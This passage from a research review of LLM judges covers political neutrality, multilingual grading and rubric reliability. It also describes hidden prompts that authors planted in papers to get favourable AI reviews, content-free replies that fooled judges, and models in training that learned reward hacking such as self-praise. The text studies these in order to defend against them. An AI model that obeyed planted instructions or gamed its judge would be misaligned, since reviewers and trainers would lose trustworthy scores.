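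*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same procedure to 12,318 pairs of texts by 11 models in 16 languages and found larger differences between judges. Three judges from different developers rated between 2.8% and 14.1% of the pairs as uneven. They agreed on which topics were worst and which side was treated better. A score such as "95% even-handed" therefore depends heavily on the judge, while a finding that a model is less even-handed on immigration than on other topics is more likely to hold with a different judge.

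For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer separately for five faults, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and language that inflames the user's own slant. Scores run from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, and strongly worded liberal questions biased answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had written to illustrate objectivity, but published no rate of agreement with human raters or with another company's model. Even the reference answers didn't score 0, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether any one of them is neutral.

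Agreement between graders can't settle that question either, because they may share a slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges with different political leanings, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The judges then scored three control texts on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-wing text averaged +50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text +15.5. Because there was only one balanced text, its score may reflect a slant in the text rather than in the judges. A larger set of controls, approved beforehand by people from both sides, would be a good test for any political grader.

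*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat countries in international conflicts, hid the countries' names from the grader. The scores barely changed, so the grader was probably not reacting to the names. This check is harder to apply to domestic politics, because an essay's support for gun control is clear even with every name removed.

### The same answer in another language

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same answers in different languages (25 languages in total) and asked whether each was correct. Consistency across languages, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), averaged about 0.3. Fu and Liu concluded that LLMs are not yet reliable judges of multilingual text.

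The kappa is low partly because all the answers were correct. A good judge accepts nearly all of them, so its verdicts in two languages would usually match by chance. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Chance agreement at that rate is 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955, so its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. The inconsistency was more serious on mathematics problems. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct solutions with a kappa of 0.24, so its verdicts in two languages matched only about 80% of the time. Since the test contained no wrong answers, it couldn't show whether a judge accepts more of them in some languages than in others.

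Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, avoided both problems by translating LLMBar's pairs, each of which includes a worse answer, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Changing the language altered 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts of four inexpensive judges, about as many as the MiniMax models changed on the same benchmark when the order of the answers was reversed. Some of the changes will be noise, and Yin didn't repeat the English version to measure how much. But all four judges were most accurate in English. In Chinese, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 87.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.8% to 72.8% for GPT-4.1 mini.

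A judge can be more accurate in English without preferring English answers. When Yin paired a correct English answer with its Chinese translation, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference when it paired a right answer in one language with a wrong answer in another. Most of its seven judges did better when the right answer was in English. The two results are compatible because Yin's judges could declare a tie between equal answers, while a judge that must choose between different answers may favor the one in the language it handles better. *Fairness or Fluency?* also covered 14 languages besides English. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where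 some did little better than guessing. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics.

Few researchers check their judges in the languages where the problem is worst. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used multilingual judges. Eight did not compare the judge with any human or reference labels, and three of those graded text in languages with little training data, such as Nepali and Yoruba. Another team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. An operator needs a sample of labelled answers, even a small one, in every language the judge will grade.

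### Three meanings of neutral

Paired tests assume that the two items deserve the same verdict. That is reasonable when the items differ only in language or in the author's name. But political opinions may rest on unequal evidence, and people disagree about how a neutral judge should treat them.

Suppose a judge marks two equally well-written essays out of ten. Essay A argues that human emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and essay B that natural cycles did. The evidence strongly favours A. Suppose also that a representative panel of the public would give A an average of 7 and B an average of 5. The three common meanings of neutrality then call for different marks:

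| Meaning of neutral | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for mirrored texts | 8 | 8 |
| Same standard of evidence for both | 9 | 4 |
| Agreement with a representative panel | 7 | 5 |

A judge that follows any one row is biased according to the other two.

The main advantage of requiring equal scores for both sides is that nobody has to decide who is right, which leaves less room for the operator's politics. This suits requests for persuasive essays, where the user has chosen the side, but it rewards false balance on factual questions. Anthropic's grader checks whether both responses offer similarly strong evidence. When the evidence is lopsided, a model can pass only by holding back on one side or overstating the other. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, climate change, gender and immigration were the three worst topics for even-handedness. The climate texts argued for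 and against environmental policies, which involve both facts and values, so the low score could reflect political slant, unequal evidence or both.

Applying one standard of evidence to every viewpoint avoids false balance, but the judge then needs accurate information about the evidence. If that information is slanted, its grades will be biased while appearing rigorous. OpenAI's grader takes a middle course by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

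A panel makes that decision with some democratic authority, though a majority can be wrong about facts and can outvote a minority on values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a version that deals with both objections. They restrict it to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and they count approval separately on each side of the issue. Let s<sub>1</sub>(y) and s<sub>2</sub>(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. The neutral answer is

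y* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s<sub>1</sub>(y) − s<sub>2</sub>(y)|,

where the frontier contains every answer that cannot gain approval on one side without losing it on the other. An answer that both sides dislike equally, such as a needless refusal, is therefore not neutral if a better one exists.

They tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues. When an answer gave each side a short paragraph, the two sides' approval rates differed by less than 5% on average. Approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the reader's own side. The ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives, while Grok's did not show this lean overall. Harrison (2025) describes an earlier study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models'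 answers. These results are compatible with the high scores in Anthropic's test, since a model may write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when asked an ordinary question.

Stray and colleagues object that the companies' own tests are proprietary, cover only the US left–right divide and don't involve human evaluations. The first objection is too broad, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, but neither company asked people on both sides whether they found the answers fair. LLM judges can't yet answer that question for them, since the judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested imitated particular groups poorly.

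No single meaning of neutrality fits every question, so an operator has to choose one for each type of question. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, uses standards designed by experts, who sort prompts into five types: factual questions, requests to argue a side, questions with loaded premises, questions about what should happen, and open-ended questions. Each type has its own rules. For example, an answer should faithfully argue a side when asked to, but should correct a false premise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says each rule comes with examples that pass and fail, and does not claim that these are the only or best definitions. The sorting can itself be political, because a question such as whether a carbon tax would cut emissions at a tolerable cost is partly about facts and partly about values. People who suspect a slant therefore need to see which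 type the operator assigned to each question, as well as the final scores.

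## How an answer can win marks without being better

Someone who wants a particular verdict can use a judge's biases to get it. A company that knows a judge favours headings can add headings to its model's answers, and few people would call that cheating. Other methods are plainly dishonest. A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge without anybody intending it.

### Instructions inside the judged text

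The judge receives the operator's instructions and the material to be graded in one prompt. The operator assumes the judge will follow only those instructions, but the judge may also treat text in the material as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

The best-known cases come from the peer review of scientific papers. Some reviewers upload a paper to a chatbot and ask for an assessment, and by 2025 some authors were adding instructions for the chatbot, hidden from human readers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints that contain such instructions. In ten, the instructions were to give a favourable review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of what to praise.

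Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, once unchanged and once with a hidden request for a positive review. Among papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, the hidden request raised the scores of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash and 68% with GPT-4o-mini, nearly always to 8 or more. It raised the scores of only 9.5% with GPT-5.4 and, depending on the conference, 9% to 13% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

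Some of the rises at the low end may be ordinary variation between runs. The models also differed in how strict they were to begin with. GPT-5.4 gave at least 88% of the papers a score below 8, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 13% to 44%, so their figures describe different sets of papers. The gap between 76% and 9.5% is too large for either point to explain. Results for a single model also varied widely. The same request raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 96% of the low-scored papers from NeurIPS 2022 and 26% of those from ICLR 2025, so a test on one kind of document is a poor guide to another.

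### What conferences and journals have done

ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, responded in July 2025 with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The organisers consider it scientific misconduct for an author to seek a favourable review with a hidden prompt, even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to use LLMs. They compare this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take it. ICLR adopted a similar rule for 2026. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the organisers to name people who break its rules to other conferences and journals that ask.

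Journals have also begun to act. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that the publisher of *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* had retracted a paper. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published work, had found a hidden instruction in a figure of the preprint, although the journal version didn't contain it. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026), published the same day, reported that Taylor & Francis had made a retraction of this kind because the study had breached its editorial policies.

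Conference organisers now also use hidden instructions to catch reviewers who let a model write their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML put an instruction, invisible to human readers, in every submitted paper to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. Among reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs, they found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of all reviews, and confirmed each one by hand. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers.

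The organisers admit that the trap is easy to avoid, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. It therefore caught mainly careless people, and there were probably more machine-written reviews than it detected.

ICML's trap is also a reason for caution about GPT-5.4's good result. In tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the trap's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. It asked for two phrases, which looks harmless, unlike a request for praise. Newer models may have learned to refuse suspicious requests without learning to ignore instructions in the material they read. If so, a test that uses only blatant requests will overstate how safe a judge is.

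NeurIPS set a similar trap in 2026, which cast suspicion on honest authors. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found hidden text in the first paper he was reviewing and rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He withdrew the objection when he found the same kind of text in a second paper. Auer also argues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of pasted reviews.

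### Cues that pass for quality

A judge can also go wrong when the text contains no instructions. Confident wording and a clear statement of importance often accompany good work, so a judge may treat them as evidence of quality. The length and formatting effects described earlier are mild examples.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded the abstracts of papers and left the science unchanged. The strongest version raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It succeeded on about 38% of papers, and on more than half of those that the model had first recommended rejecting. Rejected papers have more room to rise, though, and some would do better in a second review even without rewording. Rewording a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

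Rewording an abstract to win marks is harder to forbid than a hidden instruction, because authors normally polish their abstracts. Keeping the judge secret doesn't help much either, since the rewording worked without any knowledge of the reviewing model.

In extreme cases, a reply can win marks with a superficial cue and no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) asked judges whether each of ten replies without content matched a correct reference answer. The replies included a lone punctuation mark and phrases that only announce an answer. In the worst combinations of judge and test set, the judges accepted up to 80% of these replies. The judges included GPT-4o and several models trained specifically to check answers. A reference answer usually makes judging more accurate, but it can't help if the judge doesn't first check that the reply contains an answer.

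### Arguing with the judge after its verdict

If an operator allows appeals, the losing side can argue with the judge. Test-retest reliability measures whether a judge repeats its verdict on the same input, but not whether it keeps that verdict when the losing side objects.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each judge 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. Challenging each verdict in favour of the other answer changed 49%. Challenges that said outside experts disagreed reversed 74%.

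The judges reversed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones, so they were only slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a correct one. Since most first verdicts had been correct, 64% of the reversals made the result worse. Under the appeals to experts, the judges' agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%.

A second test produced a smaller effect. This time the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the judge's original verdict. Overall, 19.4% of verdicts changed. If the arguments had persuaded the judges, most changes should have gone towards the answer that the challenge favoured, but slightly more went the other way. The published figures imply that the judges dropped about 18% of the verdicts that a challenge opposed and about 21% of those that a challenge supported.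 They seem to have treated any challenge as a sign that their verdict was wrong.

That is enough for someone who has just lost a two-way comparison, because any change of verdict is a win. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first test, every challenge opposed the verdict and 49% succeeded. In the second, only 18% of such challenges succeeded, and it is unclear why. Both judges are also old models, from 2024.

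The judges' stated confidence did not help identify verdicts that a challenge would reverse, because it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was more useful. In the first test, challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where the judges had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed.

Dutta and Moharir did not test any defences. An operator could end the conversation after the verdict, but then the judge couldn't correct its real mistakes either. Sending the appeal to a new judge or a person who hasn't seen the first verdict would preserve some of those corrections. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to name a substantive error before it changes its verdict. This sounds sensible, but a judge that easily invents reasons could satisfy the rule without having found an error. When the judges in their study changed sides, the new explanation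 usually had little in common with the old one.

### Corrupted training data

Some developers train their own judges on collections of past verdicts. Anyone who can add examples to such a collection may be able to teach the judge to give high marks whenever some innocuous feature appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The judge behaves normally when the feature is absent, so it can still do well on every ordinary accuracy test. Good test results therefore don't show that a judge has learned only what its developer meant to teach it.

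*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, treats resistance to backdoors as something researchers still have to test systematically. As a direction for research, it suggests training judges on examples of successful attacks. Such training can't easily remove a trigger that nobody has found. Checking where the training data came from is more direct, though people who rent a judge from a provider usually can't.

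### Why the highest score overstates quality

Undeserved marks also appear when nobody is trying to get them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = quality + bias + noise.

Someone who picks the answer with the highest score is therefore picking partly for quality and partly for errors in its favour.

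Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a question averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, average zero and have nothing to do with quality. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the highest-scored answer gives these averages:

| Answers to choose from | Score of the winner | Real quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
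| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

In general, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

E(quality | s) = μ + (s − μ) · σ<sub>q</sub>² / (σ<sub>q</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²),

where μ is the average quality, σ<sub>q</sub> the standard deviation of quality and σ<sub>e</sub> that of the errors. In the example the fraction is one half, so only half of the apparent gain is real.

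Choosing the best of 100 answers is still worthwhile, because the winner is 1.8 points better than an average answer, but its score is 3.5 points above average. If the judge's errors are random, marking the winner again will expose the inflated score, because the second score will average 6.8. If the errors come from a stable bias, such as a liking for confident language, the same judge will give 8.5 again. Scores are inflated in the same way when a developer tries many versions of a model and publishes the best result.

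### Training on a judge's score

Training changes what the model writes, whereas selection only chooses among existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model can raise its score more easily with self-praise than with accuracy, it will tend towards self-praise. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is not unique to LLM judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 study which showed that training too hard on a learned reward model's scores eventually makes answers worse by a better measure.

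Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how this happens with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against a rubric in some runs, and the stronger GPT-oss-120B did so in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its marks were not used in training.

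With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of GPT-4o-mini's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected, weighted by the points at stake. This share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, so a fairly good agreement rate offers little protection once a model is training against the judge. With GPT-oss-120B as the judge, which had agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

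HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues also used, served as an outside check. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge scored best after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-oss-120B was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same three kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or treated a related statement as the required one. Each kind made up about a third of each judge's errors, although GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many errors in total.

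A model can also win marks by exploiting the rubric. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical model trained under GPT-oss-120B to the untrained one on 86% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78%. It rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for concision. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or being correct, so the model learned to include more. These quality ratings again come from LLMs, and the researchers ran each set-up only once, but the drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a difference in taste.

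Because real judges have many biases at once, Wang and colleagues introduced known ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a fixed bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

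The model began to exploit the bonus after between 68 and 478 steps. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. There were only six runs, but the pattern makes sense, because training would at first reinforce such a feature for good reasons. The riskiest biases may therefore be towards features that really do tend to go with quality, which are also the hardest for an operator to recognise as biases.

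Models also learn to praise themselves without a planted bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues mention a 2025 project in which models in training wrote long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers from a rubric-trained model averaged 0.83. When the judge marked them again, this time told to give no credit for mere claims of correctness, the average fell to 0.42. Some of that drop may be due to the second prompt being stricter in general. Late in one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of the prompts, so their scores no longer distinguished them.

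### Which defences have faced an informed opponent

A defence may stop every known attack and still fail as soon as someone designs an attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a test counts only if the attacker knows the defence, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power, and that most defences against prompt injection are no longer tested this way. The same is true of research on judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustJudge, which tested 15 attacks and 7 defences and found that the choice of prompt template alone could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 points. RobustJudge's own paper, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), acknowledges that its attackers did not fully know the defences.

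Training a model on a judge's scores is a demanding test of the judge, even when nobody means to attack it. Training reinforces whatever answers earn high scores, so the model can learn to exploit the judge's flaws without any information about how the judge is defended.

The simplest precaution is to send the judge control submissions that should fail, such as an empty answer, a fluent paragraph on another subject or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) does this to predict which loopholes a model will exploit. A loophole is dangerous only if the judge accepts a kind of empty reply that the model sometimes writes. If the judge accepts such replies 10% of the time and they make up 4% of the model's output, the model gets about one undeserved reward per training step in that set-up, or 300 over a 300-step run. That was roughly the point at which a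 model had exploited a judge with a deliberately built-in loophole.

If 300 control submissions of one kind all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that the judge passes fewer than 1% of such submissions. This is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, where a model may write tens of thousands of answers. The controls also cover only tricks somebody has thought of, and anyone who knows the list can avoid them, so operators should keep changing it. People need to check elaborate controls. They had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking agent records that Dev and colleagues used.

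To guard against prompt injection, operators can mark where the judged text begins and ends, and tell the judge to ignore any instructions inside it. They can also remove text that a human reader wouldn't see. Auer found some of the hidden prompts because he had converted the paper to another file format. These steps take little effort and are worth taking, but marking the text works only if the judge ignores the instructions inside it, and there is little evidence that it will do so against an informed attacker. Neither step helps against a reworded abstract, which contains no instructions.

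Retraining has better evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject replies without content by showing it answers cut off before they reached any substance, labelled as wrong. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) ran a new search for weaknesses, adapted to judges that had already been retrained, and the judges resisted it. Retraining is the only defence here with a favourable result against an opponent who adapted to it, but that result covers only short replies without content. Retraining also requires access to the judge's weights, and it can overcorrect, as training against biases can.

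A held-out judge, one that plays no part in training, shows when a rising training score no longer reflects better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the held-out judge's scores with the training judge's every 20 steps. It explains that a difference in strictness can't produce a false alarm, because a judge that is always too generous shifts its whole curve up by the same amount and can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice.

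The held-out judge needs to be a different model from the training judge and have different biases. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, a bonus for self-praise reduced the model's instruction-following score to 23.7, compared with 33.3 after ordinary training. The same model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where another LLM compares answers (10.5 compared with 8.5), possibly because that judge also rewarded self-praise. A held-out judge also stops being independent once developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model, because they are then selecting for its errors. None of these experiments trained the model against the held-out judge, so they don't show how well that judge would resist manipulation if it were used for training.

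Because repeated marking by a panel of frontier models is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without it. In every run, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its own score was highest at or near the end of training, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

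A program can check the parts of a task that have definite answers, and flattery cannot influence it. It can run software tests, count words or compare numbers. In *OPD Before RL*, the judge had to quote the lines that supported each mark, and a program checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. The program could not check whether those lines were true or relevant, and most of the fall in scores came from the stricter instructions to the judge rather than from the quotation check. A model in training can also learn to pass a check without doing what the check is meant to test, so the check should cover what matters and not just a sign of it.

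People still have to read some of the answers. A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare problems. If 2% of the passed answers should have failed, a reader who checks 50 passed answers at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Readers should mainly check the answers with the highest scores and those whose scores have risen fastest, because selection and training concentrate the judge's errors there. They should also read a smaller random sample to see what an ordinary passed answer looks like.

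## Whether rubrics and written reasons explain the verdict

Someone who disagrees with a score needs to know the reasons for it, and a verdict like "The second answer is better" gives none. A rubric replaces the broad question of which answer is better with several narrow ones, and most judges also write a few sentences of explanation. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues named explainability and scalability as the two main benefits of LLM judges.

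### Turning a question into points

The author of a rubric decides what a good answer should contain and which faults matter, writes each as a statement that is true or false of the answer, and attaches points. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and a four-item rubric gives these results for two answers:

| Item | Points | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
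| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | yes | yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | yes | no |
| Names an alternative, such as paracetamol | +2 | yes | no |
| Tells the user to skip the blood pressure tablets | −4 | yes | no |

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations mentioned earlier, uses this formula:

score = (points for all items that are true of the answer) / (sum of the positive points).

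Answer X gets (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.6 and answer Y gets 5 / 10 = 0.5, so X wins despite its dangerous advice. If the author sets the penalty at −6, X drops to 0.4 and Y wins, even though the judge's verdicts on the four items are the same. An operator who publishes the items but keeps the weights secret is therefore hiding something that can decide the winner.

Adding up points lets good advice offset bad advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also checks whether an answer covers enough of the rubric to pass a threshold that physicians calibrated. Answer X would still pass such a threshold because it covers everything. To prevent that, the rubric's author would have to make the fourth item an automatic fail.

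In HealthBench, the judge sees one item at a time, and a program adds up the points. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, points out that this makes each verdict simpler, because the judge doesn't have to combine many considerations into one number. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says developers also learn what went wrong, which they can't learn from a single score. People can also recheck a single item. When *Rubricon* (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same material eight times, the model's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria.

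Whether rubrics make judges more accurate is less certain. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.204 to 0.627. But the comparison favoured the rubric, because the experts had graded with the same rubric and someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt the judge used when it had no rubric.

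*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) split overall grading instructions into separate criteria, with mixed results. For one set of essays with complicated instructions, most of the split versions matched human grades slightly better (a rank correlation of up to 0.464, against 0.437). On tests of instruction following, splitting made both judges much worse, with GPT-4o falling from 0.536 to 0.167. The study attributes this partly to how the separate scores were combined.

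Yes-or-no items seem easier to grade than items with partial credit. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between LLM judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of the gap is due to chance, since random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common grades and about 0.33 with three.

Clearer wording doesn't necessarily help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. Judges can evidently share a reading that the rubric's author didn't intend. The author's intent may also shift, since researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab found that people's criteria change as they see more outputs. It therefore makes sense to read a sample of answers before finalizing the rubric.

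### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-studied case. It draws on the work of 262 physicians, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI tested the judge, GPT-4.1, against 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a response met a criterion.

The measure of agreement is macro F1. F1 for the label "met" is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with, and the fraction of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge agrees with. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by marking everything "met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on open medical models, calculated 0.672 for physicians compared with each other and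 0.698 for a newer open judge, Gemma-4-31B.

Both judges therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree among themselves, which isn't very well. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the worst criteria would help little. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. But such missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. 94% of cases had just two graders, so one careless reading was enough to cause a split.

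A larger problem is that OpenAI's test covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were conversation-specific. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4.1 were almost equally close to the physicians on the shared criteria. Yet Gemma scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points above OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark and 11.6 points above it on the hard subset. *MeditronFO* attributes this to Gemma's leniency on the conversation-specific criteria. Agreement with physicians on the shared criteria therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a judge grades the others.

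*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and tested newer judges on the specific criteria. Nine judge set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against verdicts that physicians had reviewed and reconciled. Before that review, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, a kappa of 0.51. The best judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached a kappa of 0.70 against the reconciled verdicts, but this comparison favours the judge, as did the earlier ones with median ratings. Even the best judge's score for a whole answer was off by 0.144 on average, where full marks are 1.

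Two benchmarks outside medicine make a fairer comparison, between model judges and individual experts. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three frontier models had an average kappa of 0.694 with financial analysts, while the analysts had 0.622 with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, the two best judges reached about 0.60 and the experts 0.589.

Such averages can hide a judge that is far too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three judges apply rubrics to research plans. The judges agreed with people 89% to 98% of the time when people said that a plan violated an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when people said that it satisfied the item, probably because the judges and the people treated partial fulfilment differently. Rubrics also leave room for self-preference, as the tests on failed code showed.

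### How much of a verdict the criteria account for

Many judges score each criterion and also give an overall verdict, instead of having a program calculate the verdict from the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely the verdict matches the scores, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions. The judge compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

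The researchers predicted the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f with a regression:

o<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>f<sub>i1</sub> + … + β<sub>5</sub>f<sub>i5</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>.

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the better of the two values of

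R² = 1 − Σ(o<sub>i</sub> − ô<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ(o<sub>i</sub> − ō)²,

where ô<sub>i</sub> is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict. It is 1 if the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 if they predict no better than the average does. The rest, 1 − R², is the share of variation that the criteria leave unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
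| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

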